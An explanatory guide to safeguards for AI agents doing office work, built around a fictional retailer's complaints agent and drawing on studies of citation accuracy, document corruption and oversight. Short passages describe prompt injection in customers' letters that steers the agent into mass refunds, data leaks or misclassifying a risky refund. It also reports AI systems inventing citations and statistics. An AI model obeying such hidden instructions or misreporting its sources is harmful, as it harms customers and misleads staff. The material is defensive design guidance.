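# Matching Controls to What an AI Agent Does: Citations, Approval, Reversible Logs, Separated Evidence and Permission Limits

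## What agents do at work and which control goes with each function

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses and uses tools to carry out a task, often over several steps. Businesses and public bodies use agents for office work such as summarising files, drafting replies to customers, updating records, recommending decisions, and triggering processes such as payments. These functions go wrong in different ways, and people who build and run agents have a rule of thumb that pairs each with one main safeguard. Summaries carry visible citations, and a person approves messages before they are sent. Record updates go into a log so that staff can reverse them. Recommendations keep evidence separate from judgement, and hard permission limits restrict what the agent can trigger.

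### Agents, tool calls and controls

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. Most definitions include some independent planning, and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a chatbot by its loop, in which a large language model (the kind of AI that powers chatbots) plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, and repeats the process. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, and IMDA describes most business deployments as hybrids, with fixed rules around a model that has some freedom.

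A tool is a function or program that the model can use to do something it could not do by producing text. *Agent Tools & Interoperability with MCP* (2025) sorts tools into those that give a model information and those that let it take an action. Looking up an order uses the first kind, and issuing a refund uses the second. A tool call is one request by the agent to read, write, send or run something outside the model. An agent that can only read cannot change anything by itself, but it may still mislead people.

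Here, a control is a design feature that prevents, exposes or repairs an agent's errors. IMDA uses the word more narrowly, for whatever limits the agent's range of action and autonomy (access controls, automated guardrails, human approvals), and lists logging separately. The wider definition is more useful here because it includes citations and logs, which help people find or undo errors but don't prevent them or limit the agent.

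### A complaints agent

The example here is a fictional retailer whose agent handles 1,000 customer complaints a week, or 200 each working day. The agent makes about 12 tool calls per case, or about 2,400 a day. In each case it summarises the file, drafts the reply, updates the customer record and recommends whether to give a refund. If it recommends one, it also triggers the payment. Most of the calls only read the complaint, the order, the courier's delivery scan, earlier letters or the refund policy, and a handful change something.

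Volume matters because software repeats its mistakes. A post on IET EngX, an online community for engineers, points out that a 97% success rate still leaves 3% errors, and that whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when the system is wrong. For the retailer, 3% of cases would be 30 customers a week. Thirty clumsy summaries would be a nuisance, but thirty payments to the wrong account would be much worse, so the match between controls and functions starts from the harm an error could do.

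| Function | Typical error | Who bears the harm | When the error shows | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A claim with no support in the file | The employee who relies on it, then the customer | When someone checks the file, if anyone does | Visible citations |
| Draft | A wrong message goes out | The recipient, the retailer, sometimes a third party | When the recipient reads it | Approval before sending |
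| Update | A corrupted record | The customer and every later user of the record | At the next use, perhaps months later | Reversible change log |
| Recommend | Someone accepts bad advice unexamined | Whoever the decision affects | On appeal or audit, or never | Evidence kept apart from judgement |
| Trigger | A workflow runs outside its purpose | The retailer first, then customers | After the effect, often in the accounts | Permission boundaries |

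### How each function fails

Take one case from the thousand. A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid, and she wants her money back.

According to the agent's summary, the retailer has already sent the customer a replacement, but the file contains no record of one. An employee who reads only the summary will treat an honest complaint as a second attempt to get a replacement. Anyone could find the mistake by opening the file, but the summary is meant to save people from having to do that. Citation visibility means showing the supporting passage beside each claim. Employees can then check a claim at a glance instead of searching the correspondence, and they can easily spot a claim with no passage beside it.

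A draft reply does no harm until it is sent. If the retailer sends a reply that wrongly promises a refund or includes another customer's address, it can apologise and correct the error, but it cannot unsend the message. Pre-send approval lets a person check the exact message and accept, edit or reject it before it is sent. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* gives much the same advice for standard documents, which Copilot, the company's AI assistant, drafts and people review and refine.

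Errors in records are harder to notice. Suppose the agent, while adding a note about the grinder, also overwrites the customer's delivery address. Nobody receives anything, so nobody notices until a parcel goes to the wrong house. By then, other staff and systems have relied on the record. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* cites two cases from before generative AI, the British Post Office's Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt programme, in which a system's account of events became official before anyone had properly questioned it, and the people affected had to disprove it.

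Experimental evidence suggests that silent corruption is common when models edit documents at length. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields with 19 models. They paired every edit with its inverse, so that a faultless model would finish with the original document. For instance, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. After ten such pairs (20 edits), three frontier models had lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. The errors were sparse but severe, so someone skimming the document could miss serious damage.

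That figure does not apply directly to the complaints agent. In the main experiment the models rewrote whole documents, whereas an update to a customer record may change only one or two fields. The models also did better on databases and Python code than on ordinary prose. When Laban and colleagues gave four of the models tools for reading and writing files and running code, the results got slightly worse, by about six points on average, though they caution that their basic set-up was not a state-of-the-art agent.

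A reviewer who must spot one altered field among 200 cases a day will miss some. A reversible change log records each write with enough information to restore the earlier state, so an error can be repaired even if someone finds it late. Restoring the record does not undo what people did because of the error, such as shipping a parcel, so those actions need a separate remedy.

When an agent makes a recommendation, a mistake also depends on the person who accepts it. Suppose the agent wrongly advises refusing a refund because the crack looks like misuse, and a busy employee clicks "accept". Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. It stems from what IMDA, as reported by Computer Weekly, calls automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. A good record can therefore make the next mistake harder to catch. The risk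 exists even if the agent has no power to act, and *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk already at Level 1 of a scale of autonomy. The company learns of a wrong refusal only if the customer disputes it, and it may never learn of a wrong refund because customers seldom complain about those.

The paired control shows the evidence and the judgement separately on screen, so the employee can accept every fact and still reject the conclusion. The evidence consists of sourced facts, such as the delivery scan, the customer's photograph and the policy clause, while the judgement includes the inference that misuse caused the damage and the decision to refuse.

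Money moves when the agent triggers a workflow. The retailer built its refund workflow to repay customers for faulty goods, but the agent might also use it to placate someone angry about a late parcel, or run it twice for the same order. The retailer bears the loss first, and its finance team may not discover it until they reconcile the accounts.

Another cause is prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and may follow them as if they came from its user. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, observe that the same stream of input can contain the user's intent, harmless content and text that an attacker controls. A complaints agent is vulnerable because it reads letters from strangers all day, and one letter may contain an instruction to refund every order on the account.

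A permission boundary limits which actions an agent can take, on what and in what amounts. It is enforced outside the model because an attacker who can steer the model can steer it past any rule that exists only in its instructions. The general principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. As IET EngX puts it, "If it drafts, it should not be able to send." Similarly, a payment system can reject any refund above the price of the order, regardless of why the model requested it.

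A failure in one row of the table can cause failures in others. In the grinder case, the summary's false statement that the customer had already had a replacement could lead to a recommendation to refuse her claim, then to a curt reply, then to a note on her record that she makes repeat claims. Chen and colleagues insist on distinguishing the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its cause entered the system, and argue that the placement of controls has to follow that distinction. The customer sees the curt reply, but a person approving it could miss the error, because the wording would be correct for a customer who had already had a replacement. The control paired with each function is the first one to build for it, but it will often need to be combined with others.

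### The model of 2000

The idea of splitting a machine's work by function, and deciding separately how far to automate each part, is much older than language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which system functions to automate and how far. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier ranked automation on a single ten-level scale. The 2000 model instead gives a separate level to each of four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A system can therefore gather data with no human help and still leave the decision to a person.

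The retailer's agent can collect the whole file unaided and analyse it freely as long as staff can check the analysis. A person should stay involved in the decision, and the agent's actions should be restricted. These rules already make up most of the design. Summarising is mainly information analysis, though reading the file first is information acquisition. Recommending is decision selection without the final choice. Updating and triggering are both action implementation.

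Drafting fits poorly into the model's stages. A draft reply rests on analysis, contains small decisions (whether to apologise, what to concede) and prepares for an act, but only sending it counts as implementation. The model also puts correcting an address and making a bank payment in the same stage. The rule gives them different controls because the retailer can restore the previous address from a log but may never recover the payment. Stages of information processing do not capture this difference in consequences, which is one reason organisations also sort actions into tiers by risk and reversibility.

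*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* reports that even experts have difficulty assigning work to types and levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, an earlier critic, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions and real-life observations diverge. These objections count more against the model as a theory of human performance than against its use as a checklist, which is how the five-part rule uses it. A practical warning from Parasuraman and colleagues still applies to the checklist, which is that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it. The GALA paper notes that a high level of automation at the action stage can create a new task of supervision. For example, a retailer that automates refunds needs someone to monitor them instead of someone to pay them.

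More recent frameworks also use separate levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator and the agent acts only when invoked. IMDA draws on that work for its four degrees of human involvement, which range from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit afterwards.

### A practitioners' rule

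The five-part pairing is a practitioners' rule, not a standard, though parts of it appear in many places in different forms. IET EngX divides what a system does into advice (summarise, draft, recommend) and action (send, update, trigger and several more), then applies one set of safeguards more strictly as the system moves from suggesting to executing. Microsoft matches types of task to forms of human review and calls the result "common patterns—not prescriptions".

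Official bodies have been cautious about fixing any list. In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, an account of a workshop with about 140 experts, and said that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. The participants proposed seven ways to build one, including sorting tools by what they enable, by risk, by access and by reliability, but did not choose among them. NIST's *AI Use Taxonomy* offers common terms for the activities that people carry out with AI, chiefly to help with evaluation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) starts from failures instead. Human annotators tagged Reddit posts in which people described what went wrong when they delegated work to agents.

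A list of tools would miss part of what the five functions cover. The complaints agent needs no special tool to summarise or recommend, because the model does both by writing text. An inventory of its permissions would therefore show nothing to worry about. It is as easy to read too much into such a list. Aalto University's course material *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use* describes a support assistant that can draft replies and create tickets. If the software creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, the assistant is in effect making an operational decision. If the software prints the draft ticket and waits for the operator to confirm, the operator makes that decision. The model may have written the same words in both cases, so the function depends on what the surrounding software does with them.

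## Sorting an agent's actions before choosing controls

An organisation needs to know what its agent can do before it can match controls to functions, and a product description is a poor guide. A "complaints assistant" might only read files, or it might pay out money. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a provider's first compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Classifying the agent's architecture helps less, because most agents share the same basic design.

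### Building the inventory

The inventory starts with every tool the agent can call, including tools it has never used. Connectors to email or customer databases often come with more permissions than the task needs, and an attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection can use all of them. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a user's email. It has to read the inbox but doesn't need permission to send or delete, so whoever compiles the inventory can remove those permissions immediately. The inventory must also include each piece of text that staff will rely on, because the agent can summarise and recommend without calling a tool.

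Next, the retailer splits any tool that mixes functions. For example, a "reply to customer" tool might both write a message and send it. If the retailer requires approval for that tool, the employee has to decide before there is a message to read, but without approval the message goes out unseen. Splitting the tool into "save draft" and "send" lets the agent write freely while the retailer requires approval only for sending, the step that could cause harm. Similarly, "refund" becomes "propose refund" and "pay refund", and "edit customer" becomes "add note" and "change address".

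Each action then gets five labels. The first is its function. The second is reversibility, and a workable test is whether the retailer could restore the earlier state without outside help. It can remove a note from a record, but it would need the customer or the bank to cooperate to recover a refund. The third is whether anything leaves the organisation, including queries to outside systems as well as messages.

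The fourth label is reach, the maximum number of records or people one call could affect. A tool that edits every record matching a search can reach the whole customer base, even if the agent normally uses it on one person. The last label is the sensitivity of the data. Complaints can be more sensitive than they look, since a customer who describes an allergic reaction is also disclosing health information.

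The function determines the main control. The other labels show how strict that control should be and whether the action needs another control.

| Action | Function | Can the retailer undo it? | Does anything leave? | Reach of one call | Data | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint, order and letters | Summarise | Nothing changes, but a leak is permanent | No | One customer | Personal | Access to the current case only |
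| Look up the delivery scan | Summarise | Nothing changes | Yes, a query to the courier | One order | Tracking number | Fixed form of query |
| Write the summary | Summarise | Yes, until someone relies on it | No | Everyone who opens the case | Personal | Visible citations |
| Save a draft reply | Draft | Yes | No, if the folder is private | One customer | Personal | Private folder |
| Send the reply | Draft (final step) | No | Yes | One recipient | Personal | Approval before sending |
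| Add a note to the record | Update | Yes | No | One record | Personal | Reversible change log |
| Change the delivery address | Update | The address, but not a parcel already shipped | Indirectly | One record and its future parcels | Personal | Change log, plus approval if an order is waiting |
| Propose a refund or a refusal | Recommend | Yes, until someone acts on it | No | One case | Personal | Evidence kept apart from judgement |
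| Pay the refund | Trigger | Rarely | Yes | One order | Payment details | Permission boundary, after a person accepts the proposal |

### When the obvious label is wrong

Reading carries risk even though it changes nothing, because data the agent has read can end up in anything it writes afterwards. If the complaints agent can open any customer's file, it can copy one customer's address into a reply to another, and someone could hide an instruction in a letter telling it to do so. Some reads themselves send data out. The courier receives a tracking number with every lookup, and an agent that can fetch web pages can leak a customer's details in the web address it requests.

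Reads also appear among the riskiest groups of actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models as agents. On a scale from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records had an average risk score of 4.4, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 3.6. Claude assigned the scores, and Anthropic treats them as rough comparisons, but they are still a good reason not to allow every read automatically. The retailer can limit the agent to the file for the case it is handling, and loses almost nothing by doing so.

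Drafts are harmless only while nobody but the reviewer can see them. Many programs save drafts automatically, and may put them in a shared mailbox, a team folder or a case page that the customer can open. In a team folder, the draft exposes personal details to staff who have no reason to see them. On a page that the customer can open, saving the draft amounts to sending it, so an approval step attached to "send" comes too late. The retailer has to find out where drafts are saved and who can open them before it labels the action.

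An update can also set off something that the log can't undo. Suppose the customer record has a field for replacements, and the warehouse software ships a new coffee grinder as soon as that field changes to "approved". To the agent, this is an edit to one field in one record. The log can restore the field a week later, but by then the customer has the grinder. This action is a trigger, so it needs a permission boundary as well as a log entry.

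The tool's name and settings don't show this, so the retailer has to ask the people who run the warehouse system which fields it reads. If they can hold each shipment for an hour, staff can still stop it during that time by reversing the edit. Nannini and colleagues list modifying a production database as an irreversible action, along with sending emails to third parties and making financial transactions. That seems too strict for a note on a customer's record, but it is right for a field that triggers a shipment.

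### Sorting by function and sorting by risk

Sorting by function helps the retailer choose what kind of control to build, but not how strict to make it. A refund for one coffee grinder and a refund for a year of orders are both triggers, so the retailer uses risk tiers to decide how strict the control on each should be.

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services recommends sorting an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions go ahead, but an operator is aware of them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval.

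AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a companion page on security, sorts actions by type of operation instead. Read-only operations proceed without human approval, and low-risk writes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and external communications need stricter approval, though one reviewer may still be enough, depending on the organisation's policy.

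The two AWS pages differ on whether someone must approve the notes that the complaints agent adds to customer records. Under the three tiers, a note needs no approval because it is low-risk and reversible. Under the security baseline, a note is a write, so someone would have to approve 200 of them a day on top of 200 replies. Skipping approval is easier to defend if the retailer has a working change log, because it can use the log to repair errors. The extra prompts would also add to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many harmless prompts.

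Whichever scheme the retailer chooses, the system must assign each action to a tier while the agent is running. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a language model contributing only if those rules check its answer. It advises against leaving the decision to a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because that content could lead the model to classify a risky request as low-risk. For example, a complaint letter might describe a large refund as a routine system test.

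The rules can still take circumstances into account. AWS suggests combining the type of action with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies, so that the fortieth refund in an hour gets more scrutiny than the first. Under a more elaborate proposal from Nannini and colleagues, each action would inherit labels from its type of decision, business process and domain, and the software would then adjust the oversight using live data, including the model's confidence. They concede that no existing system meets this requirement. Hidden text might also influence the model's confidence, so under AWS's advice that signal could play only a secondary part.

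An organisation can decide when a person must approve an agent's action according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. IMDA's framework lists four occasions for requiring approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries defined by the user. The organisation can then relax its requirements as the agent proves reliable. Staff might move from approving each action to monitoring the work as it happens, or to reviewing actions in batches. But a good record comes mostly from ordinary cases, so a thousand correct refunds are weak evidence of how the agent will respond to a letter written to deceive it.

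A larger gap in risk tiers is that they only determine how closely a person should supervise an action. In the grinder case, the agent only had to read a file and produce text to write the false summary, so the work would fall into the autonomous tier and nobody would review it. Sorting by function closes this gap by giving summaries their own control.

Both methods can miss dangerous combinations, because people apply them to one action at a time. Reading a stranger's letter, opening a customer's file and sending a reply are each acceptable on their own. But an agent that can do all three in one run can follow an instruction in the letter and send someone else's data to the letter's writer. After labelling the actions, the retailer should therefore check which ones the agent can chain together, and prevent those combinations where possible. Here the easiest way is to remove the agent's access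 to other customers' files.

### Irreversible actions and the EU AI Act

European Union law also addresses reversibility, but only for AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of these systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to override or reverse its output and to bring it to a safe halt.

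The article does not mention irreversible actions, but Nannini and colleagues work out what it implies for them. They distinguish reviewing an action afterwards from intervening while it is under way and from continuously monitoring the whole system. They argue that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if the risk assessment finds that its irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs a way for people to intervene in time, such as a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions.

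As Nannini and colleagues read the Act, an irreversible action doesn't need a person's prior approval if the remaining risk is acceptable. The retailer cannot unsend a clumsy apology, for example, but the apology threatens nobody's rights. For remote biometric identification, the Act itself normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rest is interpretation, and Nannini and colleagues note that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

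Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the date that applies to them are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

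The Act's high-risk category depends on what an AI system is for, so it doesn't match a sorting by function or by risk tier. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it only makes recommendations. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents outside the category, even when they process refunds, unless they feed into credit or insurance decisions. A retailer using such an agent still has transparency and data protection duties. But if it considered only whether the agent was high-risk, it would have no legal prompt to limit refunds, where it could lose the most money.

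### How people supervise agents in practice

For its study, Anthropic used Claude to label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own software on Claude. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

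That example shows why the average is a poor guide for the retailer. If its agent sends one reply per case, it takes 200 irreversible actions in about 2,400 calls a day, or roughly 8%, before counting any refunds. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls in the sample, and customer service for at most a few per cent. Counting individual calls also gives extra weight to agents that make many in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly.

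The labels are also uncertain. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, but they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

Claude also judged each call in isolation, so it could not tell whether a person reviewed the result later or whether the action was part of a test. It would not have known about downstream effects, such as a warehouse system that ships a parcel when a field changes, so the true share of irreversible actions may be higher than 0.8%. The sample covers only one provider's customers, between late 2025 and early 2026.

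To study whole sessions, Anthropic used data from Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

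Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each step beforehand and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges other possible reasons, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more input. The API data fit the same broad pattern: humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

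Anthropic argues from these findings that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures do suggest that many users would turn off approval prompts if they could. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can test and review code before releasing it. The retailer's agent, by contrast, can send a letter with a single call, and by the time an employee notices a mistake it is too late to stop the letter. Staff could reasonably watch the agent's reading and note-taking and step in when needed, but they would have to approve replies and refunds beforehand.

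## Showing the source of each claim in a summary

Citations are the main control on the complaints agent's summaries. They work only if the cited passages support the claims and the employee looks at them. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reason to doubt both.

### How software produces citations

The simplest method is to have the model write the citations itself. The retailer numbers the documents in the file, and the model puts a document's number after each claim in the summary. Because the model generates these numbers the same way it generates the rest of the text, it can attach a true claim to the wrong letter or cite a document that doesn't exist. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC and European Broadcasting Union study of how four AI assistants answer questions about the news, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had all produced plausible links to pages that did not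 exist. The retailer's software can prevent that particular error by rejecting any number that doesn't match a document in the file.

Another method adds sources after the model has written its answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) used it for an experiment on trust in their paper *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They searched Google for pages relevant to each ChatGPT answer and presented the top results as citations. A page found this way may well support the answer, but the model did not use it to write the answer.

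The same gap can exist when the model writes its own citations, because it may not have relied on the document it names. A citation that supports a claim is good evidence that the claim is true, but only weak evidence of how the model arrived at it. Suppose the agent gives the refund period as 30 days because many shops allow 30 days, and cites a clause in the retailer's policy that happens to say the same. An employee who checks the clause will find that it supports the claim. But if the retailer later shortens the period to 14 days, the agent may keep writing 30, even though its earlier citations suggested that it was reading the policy.

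Some systems instead return exact passages tied to each claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, whose references point to the exact characters in the source document. Software can confirm that each passage appears word for word in the file, which rules out invented quotations. It is harder to rule out a real passage that doesn't support the claim or that misleads out of context. For example, "We will send a replacement" is misleading if the quotation leaves out the next words, "once you have returned the grinder".

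*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often extracts lose context when two open-source research systems copy them from web pages. The full page did not support the extract in 3.8% of cases for one system and 6.4% for the other.

None of these methods is best in every respect. Onweller and colleagues cite a study that compared adding citations while generating the text with adding them afterwards. It found a consistent trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how often the citations are correct.

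### What to show beside each claim

A citation can point to a document, a page or a passage. If the file on the coffee grinder is 20 pages long, a link to it is almost useless, and the employee would have to search even a four-page letter. A passage takes a few seconds to read. The retailer should show the passage with the sentences on either side, so that the employee sees any conditions, and link to the full document.

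The summary can show the quotation next to the claim or put it behind a link. Showing it takes up space, but readers seldom click links.

A summary also has to make clear which claim each citation belongs to. Models often put one citation at the end of a paragraph, so the reader has to guess how many sentences it covers. To score such reports, Onweller and colleagues had their software apply each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. An employee who assumes the same might credit a letter with a claim that the agent never took from it. Requiring a separate citation for each claim avoids this problem.

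The retailer then needs a rule for claims that have no source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes instructions for a model that judges whether a sentence needs a citation. Under these instructions, factual claims, numbers, comparisons and attributions need one, but introductions, transitions and summaries of claims already cited do not. The retailer's software could apply a similar rule and print "no source found" beside any factual claim that lacks a citation. An employee reading her fortieth summary of the day would probably notice this label, though she could easily overlook a missing citation without it.

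A claim that something didn't happen needs different treatment, because the file has no passage to cite for it. If the agent writes that the retailer has not sent a replacement, the screen should show which shipping records the agent searched, for what dates, and that it found nothing. Otherwise the employee can't tell a thorough search from no search. In one answer that BBC/EBU examined, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute. It then told the user that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one.

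### Coverage and precision

Coverage and precision measure the quality of a summary's citations. Coverage, which researchers usually call citation recall, is the share of claims that a citation supports. Precision is the share of citations that support their claim.

coverage = claims that a citation supports ÷ all claims that need a citation

precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

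Suppose the agent's summary of the grinder complaint contains six claims, five of them with one citation each.

| Claim | Cited passage | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer ordered the grinder on 2 March | Order record | Yes |
| The courier delivered it on 5 March | Delivery scan | Yes |
| She reports that the lid arrived cracked | Her letter | Yes |
| She wants her money back | Her letter | Yes |
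| The retailer has already sent a replacement | A line in the order confirmation saying that the retailer replaces faulty goods | No |
| The refund period has not ended | None | No citation |

Citations support four of the six claims, so coverage is 67%. Four of the five citations are sound, so precision is 80%.

Both measures count every claim equally, even though the false claim about the replacement could decide the case and the order date hardly matters. An agent can also raise its scores by writing less. If it dropped the last two claims, coverage and precision would both reach 100%, but the employee would have to look up the refund period herself.

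Now suppose the customer also wrote in her letter that the cracked lid cut her hand, and the agent leaves this out of the summary. Coverage is still 67% and precision is still 80%, because both are calculated only from what is in the summary. Yet the injury may be the most important fact in the file, since other customers may have the same grinder.

An omission can mislead even when every citation is genuine. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who assessed the answer noted that these sites don't mention the two constitutional changes that made such a long presidency possible. BBC/EBU reviewers rated whether each answer had enough context to be complete and not misleading for a non-expert, and found significant problems in 14% of answers. They did not measure omission separately.

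To catch omissions, someone has to start from the file instead of the summary. The retailer could have its software list every document that no claim cites, which would expose a letter the agent had ignored. That list wouldn't reveal the omitted injury, because the summary already cites the customer's letter twice. A fixed set of questions would work better. If every summary has to state whether the customer reports an injury and include either a supporting passage or a record of the search, the agent can still answer wrongly, but it can't leave the subject out unnoticed.

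Published scores need care because measures with similar names can have different denominators. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research systems, gives an example in which four of seven citations are accurate. Its citation accuracy, which is the same as precision, is therefore 4/7, or 57%. Its "citation thoroughness" divides the same four by the ten cases in which an available source supports a statement, which gives 40%. An answer therefore scores lower if it cites only one good source for a claim when a second also supports it. The retailer doesn't need the second citation, since one sound passage is enough to check a claim.

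Standards for whether a source supports a claim also vary. Under the judging instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC*, a citation counts as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. By that standard, a passage confirming only that the grinder arrived could count as a relevant citation for "the grinder arrived with a cracked lid".

### How accurate citations are

For the BBC/EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited source did not support, answers with no sources, and unverifiable statements about sources. Gemini's rate of 72% raised the average above the rates for ChatGPT (24%), Copilot (15%) and Perplexity (15%).

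Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything from it. The study's design may have contributed, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and BBC/EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its material. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they were judging how other companies' products treat their journalism, but anyone can check whether a cited page contains a claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references it found as "ceremonial citations", which make the research look thorough but do not support the claims.

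Tests of research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations, have found similar results. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models on 130 questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who only opens the link and glances at the headline will therefore miss many unsupported claims.

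Onweller and colleagues found that two of the models produced worse citations when allowed to do more research. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The complaints agent makes about 12 calls per case, near the low end of that range, but GPT-5.4's share of supporting citations had already fallen to 46% at a limit of ten.

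A model scored the citations, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. It marked uncertain cases as failures. The rule that applied a citation to earlier sentences may also have lowered the scores, since a source could fail on a sentence the agent had not cited it for.

Other tests have produced very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, which uses tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in their systems, questions and scoring rules, so a supplier's accuracy figure means little without details of the test used.

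Coverage can be even lower than precision. Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source research systems and found coverage of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. Each system divides the work among agents that read web pages, agents that write notes, and an orchestrator that assembles the final report, so a claim may be rewritten several times before anyone sees it. The researchers compared each agent's output with its input to find where the errors entered.

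The errors fell into four types. An agent might invent a claim, rely on a note that had no source, drop the citation from a sourced claim, or cite only some of the sources a claim needed. In the system with the best coverage, only about 31% of the errors in the final reports were inventions. Most of the rest were claims the agent had taken correctly from its input but cited badly. An employee who finds a bad citation should therefore treat the claim as unverified, not false. In the system with the worst coverage, however, 95% of the errors were inventions. Its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to sources that did not contain them.

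Agents made far fewer mistakes when they summarised one document at a time. Their error rates ranged from 0.9% to 14.9%, whereas 62% of the sentences tested contained errors when one system summarised all the documents returned by a search. The agents ran on models of different strength, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to the best system. When they gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of another agent's notes, coverage rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. (Coverage started higher here because they used a larger set of questions.) A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised coverage by about the same amount. The standard errors on coverage were three to four points, so a five-point gain is only tentative evidence. Still, the first change is easy to copy. The complaints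 agent should summarise the customer's original letters, not last week's summary of them.

A complaint file is smaller and tidier than the open web, so the retailer's agent may do better than these systems. But neither Onweller and colleagues nor the other studies tested systems that cite a company's internal documents, so the retailer will have to audit a sample of its agent's citations to find out.

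### What readers do with citations

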